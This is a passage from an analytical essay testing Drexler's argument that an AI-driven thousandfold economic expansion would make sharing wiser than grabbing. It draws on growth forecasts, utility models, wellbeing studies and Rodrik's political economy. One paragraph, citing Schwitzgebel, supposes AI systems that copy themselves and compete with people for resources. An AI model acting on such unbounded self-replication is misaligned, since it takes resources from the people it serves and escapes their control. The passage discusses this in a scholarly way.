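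In principle, the growth can come in many steps. If A considers all seventeen steps before the first one is taken, and believes that a fight would end the series, it has as much to lose as if the thousandfold expansion came overnight. Drexler's requirement is about foresight, and in the talk he spoke of a decision-making horizon that spans the whole change. But officials seldom plan for growth that will arrive after they have left office or died, so in practice the speed of the expansion matters a great deal.

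### How fast the total would have to grow

The essay puts the world economy's typical growth rate at 3.5 per cent a year. At that rate, a thousandfold expansion takes about 200 years. The next table assumes a decision-maker who looks ten years ahead and would return to the starting point after a failed grab.

| Annual growth | Total after ten years | Years to a thousandfold | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|---|
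| 3.5% | 1.4 | 201 | 63% |
| 5% | 1.6 | 142 | 55% |
| 15% | 4.0 | 49 | 30% |
| 30% | 14 | 26 | 18% |
| 100% | 1,024 | 10 | 8% |

The effect increases gradually with growth, so Drexler's argument doesn't strictly need a thousandfold increase. Growth of 15 per cent a year would halve the risk that a grabber should be willing to take. Growth of 5 per cent a year would be remarkable for the world economy, but over ten years it would give his argument very little force.

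Total output has shown no such acceleration yet. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund put world growth at 3.5 per cent in 2025 and expected 3.1 per cent in 2026, with an AI boom offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, reports much faster growth in the United States, but that figure is an annualised rate for a single quarter. The IMF had forecast 2.3 per cent for the whole year.

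Most economists don't expect AI to change economic growth very much. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, compares forecasts from academic economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, unusually accurate forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030, but US growth of only 2.5 per cent a year. When asked to assume very rapid progress, with AI surpassing people at many cognitive and physical tasks, the experts raised their forecast to around 4 per cent.

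Economists gave this rapid scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to a summary of the same study, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 under that scenario was 1 to 7 per cent. Even at 7 per cent, a thousandfold expansion would take about a century. The survey closed in February 2026, before much of that year's progress in AI. That progress may not have raised the forecasts much, because the working paper finds that experts disagree mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how soon it will arrive.

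In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) believe that an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years. They suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with what people in the AI industry expect, which ranges from 10 to 15 per cent a year up to an economy that doubles annually.

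### Bottlenecks and machines that build machines

The main argument for slower growth is that production needs many different tasks, and abundance in some does little to make up for scarcity in others. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. The Anthropic Institute working paper *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) assumes a moderate degree of this complementarity. Under that assumption, if AI raised output a thousandfold in tasks that account for 90 per cent of spending and the other tasks stayed as they were, total output would rise only about tenfold.

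Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, look for weak links in the historical record. They estimate that machines have improved at their tasks at least three percentage points a year faster than workers have at theirs. Improving machines on a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, because the tasks that people still do limit output, so most of the benefit has come from automating more tasks. They estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87 per cent of the productivity growth since then would have disappeared. The precise figure deserves some caution because they used ChatGPT to decide which tasks firms had automated in which years, a measurement they call heroic.

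They then project the process forward. Automation produces more ideas, which lead to more automation, so growth speeds up. If AI continues the historical pattern, however, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In their extreme case, the whole economy automates as quickly as the computer industry has, and the model's output becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links.

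In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) considers an economy without those weak links. He supposes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do, argues that such AI could also operate robots, and asks how fast an economy could grow if it could manufacture its own workers. Using US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another, he calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output roughly every year. Today's economy consumes about four-fifths of what it produces, since extra factories are of little use without people to staff them. Robots would remove that limit, so far more output could go into building further capacity.

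The switch would take time because today's economy makes few of the necessary machines. In Binder's model, electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubles every year, a thousandfold expansion takes about fourteen years from the arrival of the AI he describes. The calculation is cautious in assuming no new technology, but it also assumes that owners reinvest nearly everything. If they reinvest half, output doubles every twenty months. Growth would also be slower if the economy gave up fossil fuels.

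Binder answers the weak-links argument by arguing that automation frees workers for whatever tasks remain. If people still had to perform one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of workers. That is well below Drexler's thousandfold expansion, but it would lower the break-even risk to about 16 per cent.

Binder disagrees with Jones and Tonetti less than their headlines suggest. All three expect very little explosive growth while important tasks still depend on people, and a great deal once machines can do everything. They differ over how soon the economy will move from one condition to the other. Binder says nobody knows whether his starting point will come in 2030 or 2050.

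Automating AI research might bring the date forward. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) draws on estimates that, with AI research fully automated, research effort would grow fast enough to more than offset the increasing difficulty of finding improvements. If that continued and nothing else got in the way, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of feedback to the rest of the economy, where higher output also pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and five per cent of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years.

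No real economy reaches infinity, so such a result shows only that the model contains a strong feedback with no limit. Korinek and Jones have both worked on models of explosive growth, but their scenarios with colleagues leave out most of that feedback. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030 and growth reaches 15 per cent a year. Physical tasks still hold research back, and AI contributes little through new ideas. They say their estimate of this contribution is probably a lower bound, and they don't assign a probability to any scenario. They also leave out robots, on which Binder's whole case depends.

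Other models produce rapid growth by assuming enormous investment. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that work on a model called GATE led its authors to think explosive growth is possible in a wider range of scenarios. But in the model, the best level of AI investment for 2025 was $25 trillion, fifty times the commitment for OpenAI's Stargate data-centre project. Either the world was investing far too little or the model overstates the returns, and we can't tell which from the growth forecast alone.

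Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* goes furthest, with a final stage in which nanotechnology allows physical labour to double in days or weeks. But Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) observes that hardly anyone has estimated how long nanotechnology would take to develop, even with a vast workforce of capable AI systems. Researchers have studied AI's potential capabilities in much more detail than the difficulty of building particular technologies.

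The two-party model also depends on what kind of output grows. Binder counts physical output and doesn't convert it into GDP, because goods that machines make in huge quantities become very cheap. Physical output could therefore double every year while measured GDP grew much more slowly. Physical output is the better measure for a military planner worried about drones and steel, but to a family choosing between futures, a thousand times as much steel is worth far less than a thousand times as much of everything, since land, personal care and much else may stay scarce. Drexler's Q has to represent whatever the actors would otherwise fight over, so forecasts of industrial output support his argument only to the extent that industrial output is what they would fight over.

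On present evidence, a thousandfold expansion within a planning horizon is a serious possibility once AI and robots can do nearly all human work, but unlikely before then. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, warns that weak links may also cause harm to arrive sooner while they delay the benefits. An economy can't grow much until machines handle most of its tasks, but an attacker who breaks one link, such as the financial system, can do great damage. Rivals may therefore gain new ways to hurt each other well before they see the growth that is supposed to make fighting pointless.

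### People who cannot make trouble for a grabber

Now suppose that B can't make a grab fail, because it has no army, owns little and does no work that A still needs. A then risks nothing by taking 90 per cent, which brings it an extra 0.59 whether the total is 1 or 1,000, and taking everything would bring it even more. The bargaining argument therefore doesn't protect B in this case, however large the total becomes.

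Automation may put many people in this position. Binder argues that governments have answered to their citizens partly because they needed them as taxpayers and soldiers. A state that got its income from machines and fought with drones would need them much less, as is already true of some rulers with oil wells. He makes a similar point about rivalry between countries. If output doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start produces four times as much. In Drexler's calculation, very fast growth lowers the level of risk at which a grab stops being worthwhile, but it may also give the leader such a large advantage that its actual risk falls by even more.

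Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how this could end within a country. In this scenario, AI companies absorb much of the economy and merge with the security state. Their owners no longer depend on anyone else's labour, so they have no incentive to support schools or a universal basic income. Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, meaning an unlikely but terrible outcome. He also thinks this concentration could prevent the expansion altogether, because people who see no use in learning would stop acquiring skills and production could shrink.

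The milder forecasts also show most of the gains going to people who already own assets. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, output in 2030 is 32 per cent higher than it would have been without AI, but labour's share of income falls from 60 per cent to 45. Workers as a group would therefore earn about what they would have earned without AI, while owners of capital would receive nearly all the extra output. In two-party terms, A takes the growth and B keeps its 0.5. Economists surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected the richest tenth of Americans to hold 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, a share that group last held in 1939.

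Lasting inequality would not by itself contradict Drexler's proposal, which leaves the rich on top. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* examines an argument that the distribution of wealth will freeze. Once AI does all the work, including starting businesses, nobody can rise by labour or enterprise. If everyone also has equally good AI investment advice, all fortunes grow at the same rate. Someone with a thousand dollars invested would then become a thousand times richer along with the billionaires. People who live on wages and own no capital would have nothing to grow, so they would need somebody to give them a share.

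In a model where utility is the logarithm of wealth, a rich actor who gives up one per cent of its holdings loses only about 0.01 units of utility (−ln 0.99). This loss is the same however large the total is, so the model gives no reason to think that growth makes the rich more generous. But the same percentage buys more as the total grows. If world income grew a thousandfold, one per cent of it, divided equally among today's population, would give every person ten times the present average income.

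With a much larger total, even slight goodwill would be enough to make the other party much richer. Suppose that A controls everything but gives B's utility one hundredth of the weight it gives its own. A then does best by giving B just under one per cent of the total. If the total is 1.5, B is ruined, keeping only three per cent of its original holding. If the total is 1,000, B ends up nearly twenty times richer than it began. If A were entirely indifferent to B, it would give nothing in either case, and if it enjoyed being far richer than others, it would have a reason to refuse.

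The same essay describes a small test of such generosity. OpenAI once limited its investors to a hundredfold return. Any further profits would go to a nonprofit, which might have used them to pay for a basic income. The company later announced plans for a new structure, and one investor said there was much talk of removing the cap. On the logarithmic model, people who could already multiply their wealth by a hundred should not have cared much about further gains. But an investor who puts one per cent of a fortune into a company would only about double that fortune with a hundredfold return, which makes the example weaker. Still, the cap came into question before anyone had the immense profits it was meant to share.

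The essay is more hopeful about governments. It argues that voters faced with immortal, unemployed plutocrats would quite likely support taxes they reject today. This depends on elections still having real power, so the essay recommends checking now whether developers instruct their AI systems to obey the company or the government when the two conflict. People who depend on wages have more influence over that choice while employers and states still need them than they would after full automation.

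## Preferences that greater wealth does not satisfy

Drexler's second premise is that a secure share of a much larger total matters far more than a larger share. This looks safe if utility is logarithmic, but logarithmic utility is only one case of a model economists call constant relative risk aversion. In this model, the utility of holdings x is x^(1−g)/(1−g), or ln x when g = 1, where g sets how quickly extra resources lose value. At g = 0, every extra unit is worth as much as the one before. At g = 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the last.

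Moving from half of a total Q to 90 per cent of it then adds

Q^(1−g) × (0.9^(1−g) − 0.5^(1−g)) / (1 − g)

Only the first factor depends on Q, so the value of the larger share grows with the total if g is below 1, stays constant if g equals 1, and shrinks if g is above 1. The next table uses the earlier bet, in which a failed grab returns A to its starting 0.5.

| g | Value of the larger share at a total of 1,000, compared with a total of 1 | Break-even risk at 1.5 | Break-even risk at 1,000 |
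|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times as much | 71% | 44% |
| 0.5 | 32 times as much | 65% | 26% |
| 1 | the same | 59% | 8% |
| 2 | a thousandth as much | 47% | 0.04% |

A government that estimated its risk of failure at 15 per cent would share a total a thousand times larger if its g were 1, but would grab if its g were 0.5. Making the total larger still wouldn't help much, because at g = 0.5 the break-even risk never falls below 25 per cent.

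If g is well above 1, the premise is very secure, but the expansion becomes less attractive. An actor with a g of 2 would turn down an even bet between becoming a million times richer and losing half its wealth. A share of the expansion would easily satisfy such an actor, but it would be hard to persuade them to risk anything for it.

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of g from 92 studies. These studies infer g from how people's spending over time relates to the returns on their savings. Publication bias makes the published estimates too high. After correcting for it, the mean is about 1 in economics and 2 to 7 in finance.

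This somewhat supports Drexler's argument, but a mean of 1 is right at the boundary, and some actors may well fall below it. The studies also cover ordinary savers facing ordinary changes in wealth, and no one has observed a government choosing between five hundred and nine hundred times its present resources. Drexler distrusts any fixed utility function over so wide a range, as his example of the two incomes showed.

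He adds in AI Prospects that some desires are satiable, so the value of further gains falls faster than the logarithm implies. A patient gains nothing from a second cure for the same disease, and nobody can eat a thousand dinners in a day. To try to find out whether people run out of wants altogether, researchers have asked people at different incomes how happy they are.

### Income and wellbeing

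In 2010, Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth found in 2021 that it kept rising above that income. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers looked for an explanation in Killingsworth's data. About 33,000 employed Americans had reported their mood by smartphone, typically three times a day for several weeks.

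Average happiness rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as Drexler's model would suggest. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent, it levelled off at $100,000. Among the happiest 30 per cent, it rose faster above that income, which corresponds to a g below 1 if the happiness scale is taken at face value. In *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, Arslan (2024) doubts the levelling off. The original analysis used a fixed break at $100,000, and when Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line.

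The effect of income on happiness is small in any case. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point per doubling. If that rate continued, a thousandfold rise in income would add about twelve points, and having 90 per cent of total income instead of half would add one more. That extra point would not justify starting a war, but people seldom start wars to become happier.

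The evidence on very high incomes is mixed. Killingsworth (2024), in *Money and Happiness*, compared his large sample with two wealthy groups, of 49 and 2,129 people, and found the wealthy happier than people earning over $500,000 a year. According to Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires*, average life satisfaction was just above 4 on a 7-point scale for people on low incomes and close to 6 for the wealthiest. This doesn't prove that the money made them happier. Oparina, Kaiser and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning in the prediction of human wellbeing*, used algorithms that did not assume a particular relationship between income and life satisfaction. They found that life satisfaction stopped rising once household income, adjusted for household size, reached about €50,000 in Germany and £40,000 in Britain. They found no such limit in the United States, but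 their American data grouped together all incomes of $100,000 or more.

Drexler's premise holds if wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, and it has stronger support if wellbeing levels off. It would be in doubt only if most people resembled Killingsworth's happiest 30 per cent.

Comparisons between countries give a larger effect. *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026) covers 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. When one country had twice the GDP per head of another, its life satisfaction was about 0.9 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10, and people there also felt better from day to day. Growth within a country generally went with similar improvements, though not in Denmark, Norway or Britain. A thousandfold expansion is ten doublings, which at this rate would add more than nine points and put almost any country above the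 top of the scale. The pattern must break before then, but surveys of today's incomes can't show where.

### Rank and other positional goods

A positional good is something whose value depends on having more of it than others. However rich a town becomes, only one of its residents can be the richest. For *Is more always better?* (1998), Solnick and Hemenway asked faculty, students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year and other people $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 and other people $200,000. About half chose the first world, giving up half their income to be ahead. Respondents cared least about position when asked about holiday time.

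*Standing in Others' Shoes* (2019) describes a later experiment of the same type, in which people chose a society for an imaginary grandchild. In the paper, λ (lambda) is the fraction of the value of extra consumption that comes from having more relative to others. It ranges from 0, where only the absolute amount of consumption matters, to 1, where only the amount relative to others does.

The logarithmic model can include λ if A's utility is the logarithm of A's holdings minus λ times the logarithm of B's. Then anyone with a λ above one third would choose the $50,000 world offered at Harvard. So the people who chose it may still have cared more about absolute income than about rank, and most of them could have welcomed an expansion that made everyone richer.

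However, they would be more tempted to grab a larger share. Suppose A's λ is one third. An equally shared thousandfold expansion is then worth 4.61 to A, down from 6.91 at λ = 0, because B's gain offsets part of A's own. Taking 90 per cent adds another 1.12, up from 0.59, because it also leaves B far behind. The break-even risk rises from 8 per cent to about 20 per cent. At λ = 1, an equal expansion is worth nothing to A, so A should attempt the grab at any risk of ending up back where it started.

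Other studies compare the effects of rank and absolute income on people's actual lives. *Social status and the relationship between income rank and well-being* (2026) covers 109 nations. When both measures were included in the same statistical model, income rank predicted people's positive feelings, negative feelings and how good they expected their lives to be in five years, while absolute income predicted none of these. In *A test of the predictive validity of relative versus absolute income*, Brady, Curran and Carpiano (2023) followed Americans over time and found that relative income was much more strongly associated with health, distress and life satisfaction than absolute income was.

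These results are awkward for Drexler, but they don't show that only rank matters. Within one country, people with higher incomes usually have higher rank too, so the two effects are hard to separate statistically. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that people in rich countries are happier than people in poor ones, which would not be the case if wellbeing depended only on rank within one's own country.

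In reply, Drexler proposes making everyone rich while leaving relative wealth as it is. That would benefit anyone with a λ below 1 and should reassure people already at the top. But it offers nothing to those who want to overtake them, and no amount of wealth can satisfy both rivals when each insists on being first.

He also expects more of what people value to be non-rivalrous, meaning that one person's use leaves no less for others. The same formula for a medicine can be used to treat eight people or eight billion, and everyone who wants a copy of a song can have one. This removes some conflicts over quantity, but people would still compete for credit, because only one person can be the first to find a mathematical proof, even if everyone can use it. Some people also want things partly because others can't have them, and free copies would make those things less valuable to their present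 owners.

### Relative wealth without envy

A person who feels no envy can still need to be richer than their neighbours, because other people treat them according to their relative wealth. Persuading people to stop worrying about what others have would not remove this need.

Suppose one of the two farmers gets water for 63 of the 70 hectares and the other gets water for 7. The second farmer is still better off than when he had water for five, and he doesn't mind his neighbour's good fortune. Then a field comes up for sale and his neighbour outbids him. They fall out over a fence, and his neighbour hires the better lawyer. The bank and the district council start returning his neighbour's calls first. The second farmer's underlying preferences are for land, fair treatment and a say in local affairs, not for relative wealth. But he now gets less of all three because his neighbour is so much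 richer.

Envy may have evolved because a neighbour's wealth probably did threaten our ancestors' safety and freedom, and a person who never noticed it would have done badly. This is speculation, but it suggests why the statistical link between rank and wellbeing is hard to interpret. People of lower rank may be unhappy because they compare themselves with others, or because others treat them worse.

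The distinction matters because institutions can limit what wealth buys, but they can't make everyone first. The neighbour's money matters less in the dispute over the fence if the courts are honest and both farmers have competent lawyers, and it matters less in the council if nobody can buy the council's decisions. Drexler thinks people object to others' wealth largely because its owners tend to use it against them, so he can treat much of the demand for relative wealth as a demand for security. The second premise therefore depends on the third, because actors who can't protect themselves against richer ones have good reason to fight for a larger share even if they feel no envy.

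Even good institutions would leave some conflicts unresolved. If two farmers want the only field next to the farmhouse, a fair auction gives it to whoever can pay more. If both farmers become a thousand times richer, the price may rise a thousandfold.

### Power, holy places and revenge

Nick Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* imagines a "plastic" world in which technology can provide almost anything on demand. Bostrom recognises two exceptions, positional goods and control over other people. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that Bostrom underrates both.

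Growth can reduce a person's control over others. Suppose a landowner enjoys having forty people wait on him, which they do because they need the wages. If they all become five hundred times richer, most of them will leave, even if he is five hundred times richer too. Machines could cook his meals and clean his house, but they could not replace his servants' obedience. If he wanted that more than the housework, he would have a reason to keep his servants poor, and therefore to oppose growth.

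In AI Prospects, Drexler concedes that the value people place on power over others "remains problematic", and he connects it with the wider question of security among unequal actors. Defences may stop a power-seeker from getting his way, but they don't give him a reason to want the same future as everyone else. The problem is worse if such people are common or powerful. Those who most enjoy power presumably try hardest to get it, so they may be more common among heads of government than among the people they govern.

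A world economy a thousand times larger would still contain only one Temple Mount, the hill in Jerusalem that is sacred to both Jews and Muslims, who call it the Noble Sanctuary. To a believer, an identical hill elsewhere would not replace it, and an offer of money for the real one might be an insult. People can sometimes divide a holy place, as in Hebron, where Jews and Muslims pray in separate parts of the Cave of the Patriarchs under heavy guard. But such arrangements depend on trust and security much more than on wealth.

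Someone who wants revenge may be worse off because his enemy prospers. Imagine a man whose brother died in a border raid, and who would rather see the raiders' village ruined than his own grow rich. In the formula for rank, he has a λ above 1, so an equally shared expansion lowers his utility because the raiders' gains hurt him more than his own gains please him. Some grievances can be settled by payment. Early Germanic law codes set a payment, the wergild, that a killer could make to his victim's family, and families often had reason to accept it rather than continue a feud. Greater wealth would make such payments easier to afford, but it would not satisfy a man who refuses to take one.

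### Aims without a limit

Some aims could be furthered by any quantity of resources. A person who believes that each additional happy life makes the world better by the same amount has no reason to stop at one planet or one galaxy, and neither does a religious believer who wants as many worshippers as possible. For such aims, g is zero, and twice the resources are worth twice as much.

Such an aim can go unnoticed while the person who holds it is relatively poor. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Moorhouse and MacAskill, explains why. People first spend on wants that are urgent but quickly satisfied. As they grow richer, further spending on those wants benefits them less and less, so they shift to whichever want has the most slowly diminishing returns.

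Suppose that A's utility is the logarithm of what it spends on itself, plus one hundredth of what it spends on building shrines, with both amounts measured in multiples of its present holdings. A does best to spend everything on itself until it is a hundred times richer than today, and to spend everything beyond that on shrines. If the total rises to 1.5 times its present level, A behaves like the logarithmic actor, with a break-even risk of 59 per cent. If the total rises to 1,000 times its present level and A gets half, A spends 90 per cent of its share on shrines, and its break-even risk is 37 per cent, compared with 8 per cent for the logarithmic actor.

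This result gives reason to doubt that wealth will make rivals content. A's present spending would not reveal its interest in shrines, so its rivals might reasonably assume that a fair share would satisfy A.

Moorhouse and MacAskill first present the shift in spending as a reason for hope. Many people have a weak wish to do good, and since that wish diminishes slowly as they spend more on it, very rich people might devote almost everything to it. But selfish wants can be unlimited too. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, collect galaxies for the sake of owning them, or want more galaxy-sized artworks than a rival has. Present behaviour is not very encouraging either. Moorhouse and MacAskill put billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, around 6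 per cent of that income, though they could give away all of it without reducing their wealth.

Schwitzgebel adds that unlimited demand for resources could arise even if hardly anyone has it now. An AI system that can copy itself and pass on its design starts a lineage, which grows exponentially if it reproduces faster than it dies out. Others then have to compete with it for resources, even if they have no interest in reproducing. If the population and the economy both grew a thousandfold, the average holding would be no larger than it is today. He doesn't assume that the competition would be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation, but he guesses that a future without competition would be unstable because a single fast-growing lineage would restart it. An early agreement to limit copying could prevent this competition if somebody could enforce the agreement for a very long time.

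### Trade between moral aims

People with different aims can sometimes each get most of what they want. In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord defines a moral trade as an exchange after which both parties think that the world is better or that they have better met their moral obligations. In an example from Moorhouse and MacAskill, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter. Bob agrees to recycle if Annie stops littering, and both think the world has improved.

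Most people might be satisfied with a happy and free society in the Milky Way, while a minority wants as much wellbeing as possible across the universe. If the first group takes the Milky Way and the second takes all the other galaxies within reach, both get nearly everything they want. Groups can also share the same resources. Those who value bliss and those who value wisdom could create a society of people who are both very happy and very wise, and each group might prefer this to having half the resources to itself.

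Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* applies this reasoning to power struggles, such as one between deep ecologists, who value nature for its own sake, and people who care mainly about animal welfare. An actor with logarithmic utility would much rather have half of everything for certain than an even chance of all or nothing, while an actor whose utility rises linearly without limit is indifferent between the two. The linear actor gains from a compromise only if fighting would waste resources, or if the parties can find a use for the resources that serves both aims.

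Moorhouse and MacAskill think that uses of resources that serve both aims will often be hard to find when both aims are unlimited, because the best use for each is probably very particular. Superficially similar aims can be even harder to reconcile. If Annie and Bob both value worship above all but serve different gods, an hour of prayer to Annie's god has no value to Bob, and vice versa. Either of them would probably gain more by trading with Claudia, who cares mainly about the environment, than with each other. The same difficulty arises at a holy site where both sides agree about which hill matters but disagree about what should happen on it.

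How much a particular moral view could gain by trade also depends on how much its supporters own before trading. Today, people who care about what happens in distant galaxies are rare and unusually altruistic. But great wealth and AI-assisted reflection could make unlimited aims of every kind more common. Moorhouse and MacAskill roughly guess that altruists would then be about ten times as common among people with such aims as in the whole population. If one person in a thousand were an altruist, altruists would still be only one in a hundred of those with unlimited aims.

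Advanced AI might make trades easier by finding good bargains and making unbreakable contracts, but the same abilities would help with extortion. Suppose Bob cares a great deal about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he hands over resources. Bob would prefer a world in which she had never existed, because if he hands them over, she uses them for things he thinks worthless, and if he refuses, the animals suffer.

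Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that, on moral views that give more weight to bad things than to good ones, carrying out a few threats could cancel most of the future's value. People with the best aims may be the least willing to threaten others, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat. A legal system might forbid such threats, but Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure everyone would agree to one or that it would last.

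## How a change in perceived options changes perceived interests

An actor can choose only among the policies it believes are open to it, and it picks the one it expects to serve its underlying preferences best. If somebody adds a policy to that list and nothing else changes, the actor switches only if it expects the new policy to serve those preferences better than its current choice does. It may then drop a policy it has defended for years, even though its underlying preferences have not changed.

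Intermediate goals can change even more widely, because they are worth pursuing only as part of a plan. While the farmers were in court, each had reason to want a sharp lawyer and a careful record of the other's pumping, and would have welcomed news that the other was going bankrupt. Once they plan to share a borehole, that news would be bad, because a bankrupt neighbour can't pay half the cost.

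An actor may also need to know what options others have. Standard game theory assumes that all players know every available move. *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) drops that assumption and starts with a simple example. Player A can stop at once, which gives both players 1, or let player B move. B then has two options. The first gives B 2 and A nothing, while the second is at least as good for B and gives A more than stopping would. A will stop if it is unaware of the second option, but should let B play once it learns of it. A government can misjudge its own interests in the same way if it overlooks something its rival would willingly do, such as admit inspectors.

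A must also consider what B knows. Suppose the overlooked move would give A a payoff of 2, and A thinks there is a probability p that B has never thought of it either. A's average payoff from letting B play is then 2(1 − p), so A should let B play only if p is below one half. In his 2018 talk, Drexler similarly hoped that institutions would come to share a picture of better policies, with everyone knowing that everyone else knew about them.

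### Other reasons for changing course

The farmers might have ended their lawsuit without any aquifer. If one farmer's son married the other's daughter, each farmer might start to care how the other's farm was doing, so their underlying preferences would change. A lawyer might convince one of them that the judge would rule against him, which would change his belief about how a policy works. Or the balance of power might change, if one farmer inherited money and hired three more lawyers, and the other settled because he couldn't afford to go on.

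Two farmers might stop suing each other over water because of a new borehole, because their children married, or because one outspent the other. If the borehole ran dry, farmers who had settled because of it would probably go back to court, while farmers whose children had married might not. A farmer who had settled because his neighbour outspent him would sue again as soon as he had the money. An agreement that rests on a new option lasts only as long as the option does, so Paretotopian goal alignment would weaken if the expected abundance failed to arrive.

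New options and new beliefs are harder to tell apart than this suggests, because people can miss an option either by never thinking of it or by thinking of it and deciding that it wouldn't work. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) covers the first case, and allows for players who are unaware even of some of their own possible actions.

Drexler is mostly concerned with options that governments dismiss. Any defence ministry could write down the policy "build defences and let inspectors in" today, but few believe it would keep their country safe. One could therefore say that Drexler wants to change a belief about how a policy works, not introduce a new policy. Whether we call this a new option or a changed belief matters less than what it would take to persuade someone. A farmer who has never heard of aquifers needs only to hear about this one, while a farmer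 who has always believed that the rock is dry will want to see a test bore.

### Rodrik's political transformation frontier

In *When Ideas Trump Interests* (2014), the economist Dani Rodrik makes a related argument about politics within countries. Economists often explain bad policies by vested interests, meaning that a powerful group gains from the policy and blocks reform. Rodrik points out that people rarely say they want a policy because it is good for them, their firm or their tribe. They appeal to fairness or the public interest instead, which they probably wouldn't do if such appeals persuaded nobody. He accepts that people pursue their interests. But any account of self-interest includes ideas about what people want, how the world works and what they can do, and changing any of these ideas can change what people support.

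In Rodrik's model, an elite can veto any change of policy, and each policy makes a good outcome more or less likely. A challenger wants a policy that would serve him better than the present one, but the elite will block him if every such policy would leave it worse off. Rodrik describes three ways the challenger could still succeed. He can change the elite's preferences, perhaps by appealing to a shared religion or nationality, so that the elite counts some of his group's gains as its own. He can change the elite's beliefs about what existing policies would do. Or he can devise a policy that nobody had considered. The elite keeps its veto in all three cases, so the challenger doesn't need a shift in the balance of power.

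Rodrik illustrates policy invention with a diagram that plots the citizens' income on the horizontal axis and the elite's on the vertical. An outer curve marks the most the economy could provide for the two groups at every possible division between them. A hump-shaped curve inside it, which he calls the political transformation frontier, shows the most the elite can get at each level of citizens' income, given the policies the elite knows about and their effects on who holds power.

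The hump rises on the left because the elite lives off the citizens and can take more from them when they are richer. Rodrik calls this the "golden eggs" effect, after the goose in the fable. The hump falls on the right because prosperous citizens are more likely to replace the elite. The elite chooses the top of the hump, which can be far inside the outer curve. In that case, both groups could be richer, but nobody knows of a way to achieve this that the elite would accept.

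Suppose that at the top of the hump, the elite has 50 and the citizens have 100. The only reform under discussion would raise the citizens to 160 but leave the elite with 40, because the elite would soon lose office. The elite vetoes it. Then someone devises a reform that would give the citizens 130 and the elite 55 and leave the elite in office. This reform passes, though the elite is just as selfish and powerful as before. In the diagram, the hump has moved outwards.

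Citizens don't always gain when the hump moves. A cheaper way to spy on dissidents would also let the elite take more without losing office, and the elite might choose a position that left citizens poorer. Rodrik's diagram shows how an idea can break a deadlock, but whether the result is a Pareto improvement depends on the idea.

One example is the reform of Chinese agriculture. The state bought grain from farmers at low fixed prices and used it to supply cheap rations to the cities. Freeing the price would have encouraged farmers to grow more, but the state would have lost revenue and urban workers would have lost their rations. From the late 1970s, the government kept the compulsory deliveries and let farmers sell anything beyond them at the market price. Suppose a village had to deliver 100 sacks at 10 yuan each. It still had to deliver them, but it could now grow another 30 and sell those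 for 20 yuan each. Under this system, which economists call two-track pricing, the farmers gained, and the state and the cities kept what they had.

Rodrik traces the idea to illegal rural markets, so farmers had tried it before officials adopted it. He also counts China after 1978 as a case where an elite benefited from the kind of reform it had apparently blocked, which suggests the elite had misjudged its interests. But Mao Zedong had died in 1976 and different people were in charge, so we can't tell how much the new policy idea and the change in leadership each contributed.

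Rodrik complains that interest-based theories explain too much after the fact. If a reform passes despite a powerful group's opposition, a theorist can always conclude that it never really hurt that group. Theories based on ideas have the same weakness, since one can nearly always find a new idea that came before a reform. Showing that the idea made the difference would require evidence of which policies the elite considered possible before and after, and evidence that little else had changed.

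### Mukand and Rodrik's later model

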